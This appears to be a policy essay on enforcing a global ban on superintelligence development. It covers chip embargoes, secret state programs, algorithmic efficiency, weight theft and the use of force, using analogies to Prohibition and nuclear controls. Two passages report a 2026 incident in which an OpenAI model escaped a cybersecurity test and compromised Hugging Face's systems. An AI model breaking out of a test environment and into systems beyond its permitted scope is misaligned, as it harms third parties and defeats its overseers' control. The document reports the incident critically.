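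Power is easier to find than chips. The United Arab Emirates and Oman each have about 3 percent of the world's Bitcoin mining, which takes more than 500 megawatts in each country at the efficiency assumed above. Paraguay and Ethiopia attract miners with hydroelectricity. Mining companies are also converting sites to AI, and the publicly traded ones have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing. But not every mining site would suit an AI data center. Ethan Vera, Luxor's chief operating officer, points out that miners can shut down instantly when electricity is short, which AI data centers can't yet do. Frequent power cuts, like those Kazakhstan had, would make a country a poor place for a training run.

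Staff would be less of an obstacle. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, and a determined host could offer all of them visas. Some would refuse to leave, especially if they could still work legally on existing products at home for good pay. Americans might also fear prosecution when they returned if the law covered work done abroad.

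Paying for the work might be harder, because a leading developer can spend billions of dollars a quarter on computing. An American company that broke American law would lose its American customers, and other countries that joined a ban could refuse to buy from it. A Gulf investment fund could cover the losses for a while, but the company would then depend on a government, and its work would begin to resemble the state programs in the previous section, except that it would be done openly.

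Relocation is a weaker objection to an American ban than Chinese competition is. The United States could make it difficult for its own companies to rebuild in the Gulf or Southeast Asia, because those places need American chips. It has much less power over companies in China, which can use domestic chips as well as the foreign ones they have bought, rented or smuggled.

### What chip suppliers could do to a holdout

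Under MIRI's draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would try to recruit all other countries. Members would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all countries to join because of the two leaders' influence. Members could respond to countries that refuse with export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, economic sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, members could use other means to disrupt AI development there.

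American lawmakers already see chips as leverage, though mostly for staying ahead of China. According to the Office of Senator Banks (2026), the AI OVERWATCH Act would write into law the current ban on selling the most capable chips to foreign adversaries and speed up exports to allies. A worldwide AI ban would use the same few suppliers to reward countries that join and cut off those that refuse.

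Such an embargo would be very effective against a country without its own chip industry, which would be left with the chips it already had and could not easily replace them when they failed. It would be much less effective if China stayed out of the coalition, because Chinese manufacturers could then supply other holdouts with the main alternative to American-designed chips. China's membership would therefore restrict AI development in other countries as well as in China.

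But even a small holdout might already have too many chips. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. A country that had collected 100,000 H100s before the embargo could still train a model the size of Grok 4.

Better algorithms would make the remaining chips more useful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 33,000 after one year and only about 400 after five. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. The draft treaty restricts research partly for this reason. If most of the world's AI researchers stopped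 looking for better algorithms, a holdout would have to find them with its own small staff and few chips for experiments, which would presumably take much longer.

The embargo would also have to overcome a perverse incentive, because the more countries give up frontier AI, the more the one that continues would gain by developing it without competitors. Miotti replies that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity, but in the If Anyone Builds It supplement Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some leaders may disagree. A leader who thought superintelligence had a 95 percent chance of bringing great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone might be reckless enough to try it.

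### Force and the danger of war

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the other powers would have to deter such a leader. If a country were determined to press ahead despite international pressure, they write, "the use of military force by signatory nations may be required". They want the coalition to announce this clearly in advance so that nobody miscalculates, and they expect that few governments would risk provoking the United States, China, Russia and other major powers together. They accept that a strike could lead to war if the target chose to escalate, but they think saving the human race would justify that.

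They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. But inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium afterward, and the United States attacked again eight months later. A strike on a frontier AI data center might achieve more, because the building is large and hard to protect, and a country under an embargo could not replace the chips. Uranium is much easier to move into a tunnel. Still, a government that expected an attack would have a strong reason to divide its chips among smaller hidden sites, even if this slowed the work.

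Critics can reasonably object that such enforcement could itself cause a catastrophe. The holdout might have nuclear weapons, or an ally that does, and a limited strike could escalate out of control. A coalition might also mistake a data center that serves an existing chatbot for a training site and start a war over a lawful business. Intelligence can be wrong, as it was in 2003, when the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons programs that turned out not to exist.

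Justifying force also requires more certainty that superintelligence would be catastrophic than justifying a treaty does. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate an agreement. Suppose a holdout has a 20 percent chance of building superintelligence if nobody attacks it, and superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Destroying the project then removes a 2 percent risk of extinction. If bombing it carried a similar risk of nuclear war, many governments would hesitate, although a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. If they are right, the strike would remove a risk of nearly 20 percent and be much easier to defend.

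A holdout can make the same calculation. If it believes most members of the coalition think the chance of extinction is closer to 10 percent than to certainty, it may conclude that they are bluffing.

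## Would AI developed in secret be more dangerous?

A developer hiding from a ban would probably take less care than a legal one, but it would also work more slowly and be less likely to finish. Some critics of a ban borrow an idea from drug policy and argue that developers short of chips would learn to build powerful AI with less equipment. Other critics expect developers in hiding to neglect safety.

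### The iron law of prohibition

Richard Cowan, who later ran NORML, a group that campaigns to legalize marijuana, named the iron law of prohibition in a 1986 essay on crack cocaine. Undark's *How Iron-Clad Is the Iron Law of Prohibition?* (2023) gives his wording as "the more intense the law enforcement, the more potent the drugs will become". The idea is that smugglers want to fit as much value as possible into the least space.

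Economists call the mechanism the Alchian–Allen effect, after Armen Alchian and William Allen, who described it in a 1964 textbook. Adding the same fixed cost to a cheap product and an expensive substitute makes the expensive one cheaper relative to the other, so people buy relatively more of it. Suppose a bottle of beer costs 50 cents and a same-sized bottle of whiskey, with eight times as much alcohol, costs $5. A ban then adds a smuggling cost of $2 to each bottle.

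| | Beer | Whiskey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal price per bottle | $0.50 | $5.00 |
| Price with smuggling cost | $2.50 | $7.00 |
| Increase | 400% | 40% |
| Legal price of one beer's worth of alcohol | $0.50 | $0.63 |
| Smuggled price of one beer's worth of alcohol | $2.50 | $0.88 |

Whiskey goes from ten times the price of beer to less than three times, and becomes much the cheaper way to get drunk.

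Irving Fisher's figures for price increases under Prohibition, more than 700 percent for beer and 270 percent for spirits, are less lopsided. A flat charge per bottle would produce these increases only if a bottle of spirits had cost about 2.6 times as much as a bottle of beer before Prohibition. The real ratio was probably higher, so bootleggers must have had higher added costs per bottle for spirits than for beer.

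Drinkers did switch to stronger drinks. According to the Cato Institute, spirits and fortified wine went from 40 percent of alcohol consumption to almost 90 percent, and people quickly returned to beer and wine after repeal. The return is the best part of the evidence, because a long-term change in taste would not have reversed when the law did. Mark Thornton's paper for the Cato Institute adds that most estimates put the strength of Prohibition-era drinks at 150 percent or more of the strength of drinks before or after. (Undark reports this as an increase of 150 percent, which would be a much bigger change.)

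Thornton's version of the law is broader than Cowan's because it also predicts that banned products will vary more in strength and contain more dangerous impurities. Deaths from poisoned liquor rose from 1,064 in 1920 to 4,154 in 1925, though the government's own additives contributed to the increase.

### Fentanyl and the exceptions

The main modern example is fentanyl. In 2017 the public health researchers Leo Beletsky and Corey Davis argued that crackdowns had pushed American opioid users from prescription painkillers to heroin and then to fentanyl. Fentanyl is so compact that one pound makes 200,000 pills and a year's supply for the whole United States would fit in a single truck, according to *New Drugs, Old Misery* (Caulkins and Humphreys, 2023).

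But they doubt that compactness explains fentanyl's success. Fentanyl costs up to 100 times less per dose to produce than heroin, so traffickers would have had a reason to switch even if smuggling were free. The iron law also doesn't easily explain why fentanyl, which chemists first made in 1959, became a major street drug only around 2015, even though heroin was illegal throughout. Caulkins also told Undark that much of the fentanyl reaching the United States comes in pills that are less than 2 percent fentanyl. Smugglers who cared mainly about bulk would press the pills after crossing the border.

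Legal products can become stronger too. The average potency of seized cannabis never exceeded 5 percent before 2000, but within a few years of legalization, cannabis flower sold in licensed stores averaged more than 20 percent. This is good evidence that potency has causes other than enforcement, though it does not show that enforcement has no effect. Beletsky now calls the iron law of prohibition a useful rule of thumb and concedes that it is "not an ironclad law".

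Controls on ingredients can even make a drug weaker. Methamphetamine lost most of its purity after the United States acted against ephedrine suppliers in 1995, and fentanyl has become weaker since 2023. CISSM's *New Study Finds Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Linked to Recent Drop* notes that the fall in overdose deaths has lasted longer than many experts would have expected, even though fentanyl producers can still get other chemicals.

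A drug shortage may eventually bring in a stronger substitute, but it doesn't have to. *The Baltic and Nordic responses to the first Taliban poppy ban* (Caulkins, Tallaksen and colleagues, 2024) reports that after the Taliban banned opium poppy in 2000, Estonia's market switched from heroin to fentanyl, Norway's returned to heroin, and Finland's moved to buprenorphine, an opioid with a lower risk of overdose. The Taliban's 2022 ban may have similarly mixed results. The UN's *World drug report 2026* warns of a possible "permanent shift" toward synthetic opioids, according to Drink and Drugs News' *Global opioid market at a ‘turning point’, says UNODC*. But *Will synthetic opioids become a bigger drug problem in Europe?* (Griffiths, 2026) finds that heroin still dominates the European market.

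### What would "potency" mean for AI?

The alcohol analogy does not imply that secret AI would be more capable than legal AI. Whiskey is easier to hide than beer because it is more compact for the same amount of alcohol, but a more capable AI model usually takes more chips to train, and a secret developer has to hide the chips, buildings and power supply. In the short run, a shortage of chips should therefore produce weaker AI, much as the shortage of ephedrine produced weaker methamphetamine.

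However, if every chip cost the same amount to hide, that would favor the fastest chips. Smugglers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2025, but legal buyers were switching too, so this is weak evidence for the iron law.

Better algorithms are the closest parallel to stronger liquor, because they get the same capability from fewer chips. Any developer saves money by using fewer chips, but a secret one also becomes harder to find, so it has an extra reason to look for such algorithms. The danger would come later, when another group could use them to build the same AI at a smaller site.

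### Did chip controls make Chinese developers more efficient?

American export controls offer a partial test, because they made chips scarce for Chinese companies without banning their work. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 modified to comply with the export rules. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares this with Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 30.8 million chip-hours on the better H100 and performed about the same or worse.

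Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) concluded that "scarcity fosters innovation" and that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Fortune (2026) made a similar argument and quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that researchers short of computing power "come up with extremely smart algorithms". Huang has an interest in this view because Nvidia wants to sell chips to China.

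The comparison with Llama makes scarcity look more productive than it was. Llama uses all of its 405 billion weights on every piece of text, about eleven times as many as DeepSeek V3, which uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion. The difference in chip-hours is also elevenfold, and the two companies trained on similar amounts of text. Google researchers had built very large language models with DeepSeek's design, called a mixture of experts, by 2017, so the design was not a response to the controls.

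Some of DeepSeek's other methods do seem to be responses to the export controls. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, accepts that many of them suit chips with slow connections to one another, which was the main weakness of the H800. But it argues that every leading AI company was already seeking efficiency to save money. DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund, was obsessed with fast computing before the controls existed.

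The long-term trend supports this objection. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) reports that better algorithms had halved the computing power needed for a given performance roughly every eight months for 12 years. That is 18 halvings, or a 260,000-fold reduction, most of which came before October 2022. American companies are also still working on the same techniques. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described both Chinese and American developers storing models in less precise numbers to save memory.

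DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang estimated that the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results.

If scarcity made developers much more inventive, Chinese companies should also have been catching up. Epoch AI finds that their models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. DeepSeek designed V4 to get more out of limited computing power, but the research firm Trivium China (2026) judged that it "clearly lags" the leading American models. Still, staying seven months behind with far fewer chips is an achievement, and greater efficiency may partly explain it.

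Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that a developer with a tenth of its rivals' computing power probably can't fully make up the difference by being more efficient. Copying rivals through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, might reduce the computing power it needs several-fold. The smaller developer has no clear advantage in inventing new methods, because experiments take chips and the richest companies can pay for the best researchers. Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of chips, developed modern language models and the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

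On this evidence, the controls affected which methods Chinese developers worked on more than how quickly they improved. A worldwide ban would probably slow progress in algorithms, because it would also stop the big companies whose ideas and models others copy. Slower progress would make secret training much easier to detect, because it would require more chips and power. After five years of threefold annual improvement, a run that now needs 100,000 H100s would need only about 400, drawing half a megawatt. At half that pace, it would still need about 6,400 chips and eight megawatts. Epoch AI points out that some improvements, including the transformer, reduce computing needs more in large training runs than in small ones, so a small secret program might gain less than the trend suggests.

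Even at the slower rate, algorithmic progress would make a ban harder to enforce over time, so MIRI's draft treaty restricts research on more efficient algorithms. Yudkowsky and Soares admit in the If Anyone Builds It supplement that no law can stop scientists from thinking about such algorithms in private, but scientists would still need to develop and test their ideas to produce a working training method.

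### Would hidden developers take less care?

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose argued against a pause on safety grounds. Belrose expected illegal laboratories to appear in countries that had paused and to rent chips remotely from countries that had not. Belrose wrote that these laboratories "would presumably put much less emphasis on safety than legal ones". This is a guess, but there are good reasons for it.

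No outside evaluator could test a secret model, and its developer could not report an accident without exposing itself. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI disclosed this publicly and to European regulators. Other companies could then check their own tests for the same weakness. The developer of a secret model would have strong reasons to hide such an accident, as Soviet officials hid the cause of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak.

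Hidden developers also wouldn't publish safety research, though they could read everyone else's and so would know about many safety problems. But outsiders could not correct the developers' mistakes or make them spend money on precautions.

Drug markets provide some evidence that disrupting supply can make a product more dangerous without making it stronger. Undark describes a study of Indianapolis in which fatal overdoses rose near the sites of police opioid seizures for three weeks afterward. Jennifer Carroll, one of the researchers, attributes this mainly to users losing a familiar supply and no longer knowing what dose to take. The parallel with AI is imperfect because drug dealers sell to strangers who bear the risk, whereas a government that built a superintelligence in secret would be among the first exposed to it and so would have a better reason to test it carefully.

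A secret AI program would have reasons to hurry. At a discovery rate of 10 percent a year, a crude estimate from past secret programs, two extra years of safety testing would carry a 19 percent chance of exposure. Fear that another country was cheating would add to the pressure. But companies developing AI legally also rush to beat their competitors, and a government that believed it had the only program might feel less pressure than those companies do now.

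Legal development isn't very open either. The leading companies have stronger models than the ones they have released, and outsiders know only part of what happens inside the companies. LawAI cites assessments suggesting that American state laws may be poorly equipped for incidents like OpenAI's. Critics of a ban should therefore compare secret projects with companies as they actually operate, not with a fully transparent industry. The comparison still favors the companies, because they have named managers, customers and employees who can talk to reporters, and offices that regulators can enter.

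Restrictions can reduce openness even without a ban. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that American sanctions and chip controls led Chinese owners to disclose less about their supercomputers, particularly if they were using smuggled chips. But this had a limited effect on what researchers could find, and the number of Chinese systems they added to their database rose again in 2024.

### Would isolation slow them down?

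Some supporters of a ban would welcome underground research. One argued in an online discussion that the main danger comes from thousands of researchers who can share their work freely, because each breakthrough depends on knowing the last. In this view, small underground teams can't publish, so each has to repeat the others' discoveries, and they can't sell AI services or raise money from investors. The same person thought it very unlikely that governments could drive AI research underground, and argued only that doing so would be desirable.

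A simple model shows how large the effect of isolation could be. Suppose superintelligence requires ten more breakthroughs in sequence, and one team working alone takes an average of ten years to make each one. The table gives the median time until the first team finishes.

| Number of teams | If they share every result | If they share nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 2 years | 43 years |
| 5 | 19 years | 66 years |

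Isolation slows 50 teams by a factor of about 20. It also makes the number of teams much less important, because an extra team that shares nothing helps only if it is the fastest.

Recent history suggests that sharing speeds up AI research. A small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several companies built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Epoch AI suggests that just knowing something is possible can lead others to work on it, but secret teams wouldn't learn of each other's successes.

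The reply is weak because it assumes secret teams would be small. A government could put a few thousand researchers in one program and let them talk to each other, which would restore much of the benefit of sharing. It could also fund the work without customers or investors. The program would still lack outside ideas, and a shortage of chips would slow its experiments. But isolation is a much weaker reason to discount the danger from governments than the danger from criminals and rogue startups. If algorithm research stayed legal, published breakthroughs would make every secret team less isolated.

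### How careless would a secret program have to be?

Secret developers may be both more careless, as critics of a ban argue, and less likely to succeed, as supporters argue. The overall risk depends on the chance that a secret program succeeds and the chance that the AI it builds causes a catastrophe.

Suppose that without a ban someone would certainly build superintelligence, with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Suppose also that under a ban one government runs a secret program with 1.5 million H100e. Its chance of finishing undetected, estimated earlier, depends on how much work remains when the ban starts. The table shows how dangerous the secret system would have to be for the total risk to equal the risk without a ban. The last column repeats the calculation assuming that legal development carries only a 1 percent risk.

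| Work left when the ban starts | Chance of finishing undetected | Break-even danger if legal risk is 10% | Break-even danger if legal risk is 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 9% | over 100%, so impossible | 11% |
| 1 year | 45% | 22% | 2.2% |
| 3 months | 82% | 12% | 1.2% |

With a year of work left, a ban would raise the total risk only if the secret program were a little more than twice as dangerous as a legal one, which is easy to imagine. If a legal program carried a 10 percent risk, that threshold would be 22 percent for one secret program and about 11 percent each for two independent ones, so with two, the developers would need to be only slightly more careless. With three years left, a single secret program could not raise the total risk above the 10 percent expected without a ban, however careless it was.

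The critics' case is therefore strongest if the ban comes late, several governments cheat, or legal companies would have built superintelligence fairly safely. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, secrecy can hardly make a finished system more dangerous. They need only assume that secrecy makes developers slower or less likely to finish one.

The calculation leaves out deliberate misuse, which better safety work would not prevent. A careful government might build a superintelligence that obeyed it perfectly and then use it to dominate every other country. Companies developing AI legally could also concentrate power dangerously, but their rivals and governments would have a better chance of noticing in time.

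## Where do both analogies fail?

Liquor and enriched uranium are physical goods. Someone who steals a barrel of liquor or a cylinder of uranium has only that much, and anyone who wants more has to make it. A trained AI model is a file, so one theft could supply everyone who has suitable chips. Developers also need less computing power each year to train a model of a given capability. If the people who fear superintelligence are right, a ban that stopped almost every project could still fail because of one it missed.

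### Theft that leaves nothing missing

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, compare the result with a country's records and ask about any shortfall. They could not do this with model weights, because a thief who copies them leaves the original in place. The copy works just as well and can itself be copied. DeepSeek v3 is 671 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

The AI Futures Project would therefore keep new models in secure data centers, where guards would search people for storage drives, according to Astral Codex Ten. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the project's scenario, would also limit the public flow of data out of research sites to about a megabyte a second. A thief using all of that capacity could copy a model the size of DeepSeek v3 in eight days. But everything that left would go into a public database, so the thief would have to disguise the weights as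 other data, and hiding them in a thousandth of the traffic would take 21 years.

According to the supplement, a leak of weights would likely speed up secret programs greatly and increase misuse, though neither would necessarily be fatal. The supplement describes strong protection for weights as probably necessary once AI is as capable as the best human experts.

A company that publishes its model's weights loses control of them as completely as if they had been stolen. In 2026 the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable, fearing that people would use it for hacking and terrorism, and lifted the ban after Anthropic promised extra safeguards. In July, Astral Codex Ten expected open-weight models to become as capable as Claude Fable within 6 to 12 months, and nobody could add safeguards to those models after their release.

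Copying only spreads what someone has already built, though, so a ban on training better models could survive a leak.

### Contraband that people can memorize

A. Q. Khan's centrifuge designs also spread, but his customers still had to build the machines, just as secret AI developers would still need chips.

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak under three sets of rules. About 67 percent would leak if companies published nearly all their research, 47 percent if researchers worked inside secure sites but could go home, and 14 percent if they could neither leave nor send messages out. These are very rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts. They recommend publication even though it leaks the most, because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret programs.

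Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to publish clever new algorithms. In *Why a research ban?*, from the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement, they suggest that this would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations, and leave the police to deal with the rest. If tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, a few dozen would carry on at that rate of deterrence. No evidence supports the 99.9 percent figure, and those few dozen would presumably be unusually determined.

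Restricting knowledge has some precedent. A participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* notes that the United States has limited what experts may publish about military radar since the Second World War, and that nuclear weapons experts face even stricter rules. But governments ran much of that research from the start. AI researchers have already published many of their most important ideas, including the transformer, and people would still know them after a new law took effect.

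Some of what people call algorithmic progress is much harder to carry away. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of the gains may come from better training data. The leading companies spend billions of dollars on data, and nobody can memorize a large dataset. A secret program might therefore learn how a rival's model works but be unable to reproduce it cheaply.

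### How fast is the requirement falling?

Modern centrifuges use about a fiftieth of the electricity that gaseous diffusion needs for the same enrichment. AI developers may be making a comparable saving in computing power every two years or so.

The familiar estimate, that the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, comes from models released between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar estimates, in which the requirement halves every six to eight months. Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a fall of between 16-fold and 60-fold a year among models from 2023 to 2025. It forecasts a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an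 interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. MIRI wants a ban, and the high figure makes a ban look more urgent, but it also makes MIRI's own treaty look harder to enforce.

The estimates differ so much because the data are poor. Researchers typically pick a test score, find the models that reached it with the least computing power, and draw a line through them. Companies often don't disclose how much computing power they used, so a line may be based on only a few models. Epoch AI has seen lines that imply the computing power needed to reach a score fell 30,000-fold in a year. Some models also do better on tests than in real work, which makes progress look faster than it is.

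The AI Futures Project worries about the point at which ordinary academic hardware could train a dangerous AI, because nobody could then verify a deal. Suppose that means 100 H100s, which cost about $4 million. The table shows how long the fall would take from two starting points. One is the standard cluster of 100,000 H100s. The other is 1.5 million, the size of the largest known AI data center according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). (This is Colossus 2, which Epoch's ranking by power put at 1.1 million.)

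| Annual fall in chips needed | Years from 100,000 chips to 100 | Years from 1.5 million chips to 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50-fold | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 20-fold | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10-fold | 3 | 4.2 |
| 3-fold | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| 2-fold | 10 | 14 |
| 1.3-fold | 26 | 37 |

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI 2040 team thinks academic hardware would become a pressing problem within a few decades. The team wants to slow algorithmic progress drastically, and the table suggests that control could last that long only if progress slowed to around 1.3-fold a year, which is below both Epoch's and MIRI's ranges.

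Slowing algorithmic progress would not be enough, because chips are getting cheaper too. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys has grown 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, the $4 million that now buys 100 H100s would buy the equivalent of 100,000 in about 17 years, even without better algorithms. A ban meant to last 30 years would probably have to restrain chipmakers as well. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* would rely mainly on restricting the supply of computing power, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

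Progress under a ban would probably be slower than these rates imply, because they measure how little computing power developers need to match a level of ability that someone has already reached, often with help from the better model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of a larger one's abilities with 3 percent of the computing power. Its developers needed the larger model to build it.

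Small training runs also gain less from some improvements. In one experiment, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger.

A sudden breakthrough could still make the table irrelevant. One reply in the discussion under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* is that radical new designs that need far less computing power have been rare. That is reassuring, but developers have been getting more chips every year, so they have had less reason to look for such designs than they would under a ban.

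### No fallout to collect

The United States learned of the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 because British and American weather planes collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials did not want to believe it. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that there will probably be no comparable way to detect the first deployment of a superintelligence. Its developers and their rivals might not recognize what had happened for some time.

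Illegal drinking also left evidence in deaths and arrests, which economists can use to estimate how much people drank during Prohibition. An AI training run uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, but these show only that many computers are working. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, objects in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that data centers also stream movies and process online orders. Kaplan writes that treating every large data center as an attempt to build superintelligence is like assuming that all speedboats off South America are running drugs.

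The comparison is less damaging than Kaplan intends, because a coast guard can stop a speedboat and search it. But inspectors at a data center have limited time to catch a banned training run. Once training ends, the developer can move the finished model to a much smaller site and use the original chips for something lawful.

### When halving the problem isn't enough

A ban that halved drinking would save lives for as long as it lasted, but halving the number of AI projects might achieve very little. Suppose there are 12 projects, each with an independent 5 percent chance a year of building superintelligence.

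| Projects still running | Chance that at least one succeeds within ten years | Median wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 99.8% | 1.1 years |
| 6 | 95% | 2.3 years |
| 1 | 40% | 13.5 years |
| 1, working 7.5 times slower | 7% | 101 years |

Closing half the projects delays development by about a year, and closing all but one delays it by more than a decade. Depriving the remaining project of chips helps far more than the closures do. (The slowdown of 7.5 is the rough figure for a secret program with 1.5 million H100e.) The number of violators is therefore a poor measure of whether an AI ban is working. The speed at which the best-equipped violator can work would be a more useful one.

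Nuclear weapons fall in between. Each new nuclear-armed country adds to the danger, but nine countries have the bomb and nobody has used it in war since 1945. A treaty that slowed its spread could therefore do a lot of good even if several countries still got it.

Supporters of a ban can accept all this and reply that they are trying to gain time. Axios describes the AI Futures Project as believing that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. In the project's scenario, developers pause in the mid-2030s at AI about as capable as the most brilliant humans, then plan to use it for around ten years to work out how to make more powerful systems safe. By this standard, a ban that collapsed after ten years could still have succeeded. The 1995 controls on methamphetamine ingredients gained only a few months, and nobody had a plan for using that time.

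Delaying AI also carries risks, and Astral Codex Ten lists dangers that AI might help to prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The total risk from these grows with the length of the delay, so Astral Codex Ten would accept a delay of decades but not centuries.

Delay can also make a later collapse worse. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates the danger of letting chips accumulate while governments hold back algorithms. Under *AI 2040*, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes AI research about five times faster, a collapse in 2040 would compress a year of runaway progress into less than a day. The objection is much weaker against MIRI's treaty, which would not let chips accumulate for research that governments had forbidden.

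### If superintelligence isn't a catastrophe

Many people reject the premise that superintelligence would be catastrophic. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that today's language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and that intelligence does not make a system want to dominate anyone. Kaplan agrees with the second point, writing in Persuasion that computers have no goals except those people give them. Kaplan adds that self-improvement eventually runs into limits, just as a web browser can get faster but can never load a page before the user asks for it.

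Kaplan also cites the OpenAI model that broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The model finished its task and reported the results rather than pursuing goals of its own. OpenAI had disabled its safeguards and told it to look for advanced ways of breaking in, so the incident is poor evidence that AI will rebel. But the model broke into another company's systems to cheat on a test, which shows that an AI can do harm while pursuing a goal that people gave it. Kaplan's argument does not rule out a far more capable system doing the same.

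If LeCun and Kaplan are right, an illegal laboratory is not much more alarming than a legal one, and even a ban that nobody evaded would be a mistake. They don't need the argument that development would go underground. Kaplan emphasizes what a ban might cost, starting with self-driving cars that could prevent most of the million or more deaths on the world's roads each year. (Most proposals would leave self-driving cars legal, because they do not require superintelligence.)

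### Regulating chips like Xanax

In July 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, offered a third comparison: the way the United States closely tracks addictive medicines such as the tranquilizer Xanax and the stimulant Adderall. Factories that make them must register and submit to inspections. Pharmacies face similar rules and record each sale in a database that doctors can check. *AI 2040* proposes regulating chip factories, their customers and data centers in much the same way.

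Alexander answers critics who called chip regulation a global surveillance state by pointing out that Xanax regulation hasn't produced one. Patients and doctors put up with paperwork and occasional shortages, but a month's supply costs about $14 and most other people never notice the rules. The ban on cocaine, by contrast, brought no-knock raids and drug-sniffing dogs. Chips should be easier to regulate than Xanax because fewer factories make them and larger companies own those factories.

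The direct costs also look small. Alexander guesses that chip prices would rise by a few percent. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that verification would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center, or $38 million to $380 million for a one-gigawatt site. Alexander adds that the Trump administration's January 2026 export rules already require chipmakers to check their customers, their customers' customers and the security of the buildings where the chips go.

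The comparison with Xanax fits the lawful side of an AI ban better than either of the main analogies. Prohibition closed most of the legal alcohol industry, and few private companies enrich uranium. Under most proposals for an AI ban, however, companies would keep selling AI products and using enormous numbers of chips, much as drug companies keep making Xanax.

But the comparison is better evidence that controls can be tolerable than that they would work. The same system covered prescription opioids, and large quantities still reached people who misused them. Drug regulators can tolerate some diversion, whereas an AI ban might fail if one government diverted enough chips. Inspectors would also have to check what the chips were computing, which is more intrusive than counting pills. *AI 2040* proposes eventually installing software that would let either the United States or China halt the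 other's chips, a power no foreign government has over American pharmacies.

Many of Alexander's readers were more worried about their own computers. AI chips are closely related to the graphics cards in gaming PCs, and both mostly do the same kind of arithmetic. Alexander replies that AI chips cost far too much for home use, and that nobody would need a license for a laptop or phone. *AI 2040* would consider restricting consumer chips only if production were on course to reach about twice today's level, which at current growth would happen in the mid-2030s. Governments might then tax the chips, or make manufacturers redesign them so they could not train AI.

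The chip redesign alarmed readers most. Some doubted that a chip could be good at graphics and useless for AI unless it monitored what its owner was doing. Others expected manufacturers to design chips just below any legal limit, and regulators to lower the limit in response until it covered ordinary computers. One wanted a guarantee that the rules would never apply to anything that could run from a household outlet.

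Other readers answered that laws draw arbitrary lines all the time, and that specialized AI chips are already easy to tell apart from gaming cards. One found that renting out a gaming card for AI training would earn only a few dollars a month, barely more than the cost of the electricity. The defenders are right about today's hardware, but the critics are thinking about a time when better algorithms let ordinary hardware train dangerous models, which could come well before the mid-2030s if the faster estimates are correct. By then, rules that now resemble pharmacy inspections might have to extend into people's homes.

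Alexander concedes that banning new open-weight models would be a real loss of freedom. *AI 2040* tries to make up for it by forcing companies to publish their research, but Alexander worries that a less idealistic government would adopt the ban without the publication requirement.

### The four cases compared

The table treats training and released models separately because a ban could control one far more easily than the other.

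| | Liquor and drugs | Uranium enrichment | Frontier training | Open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
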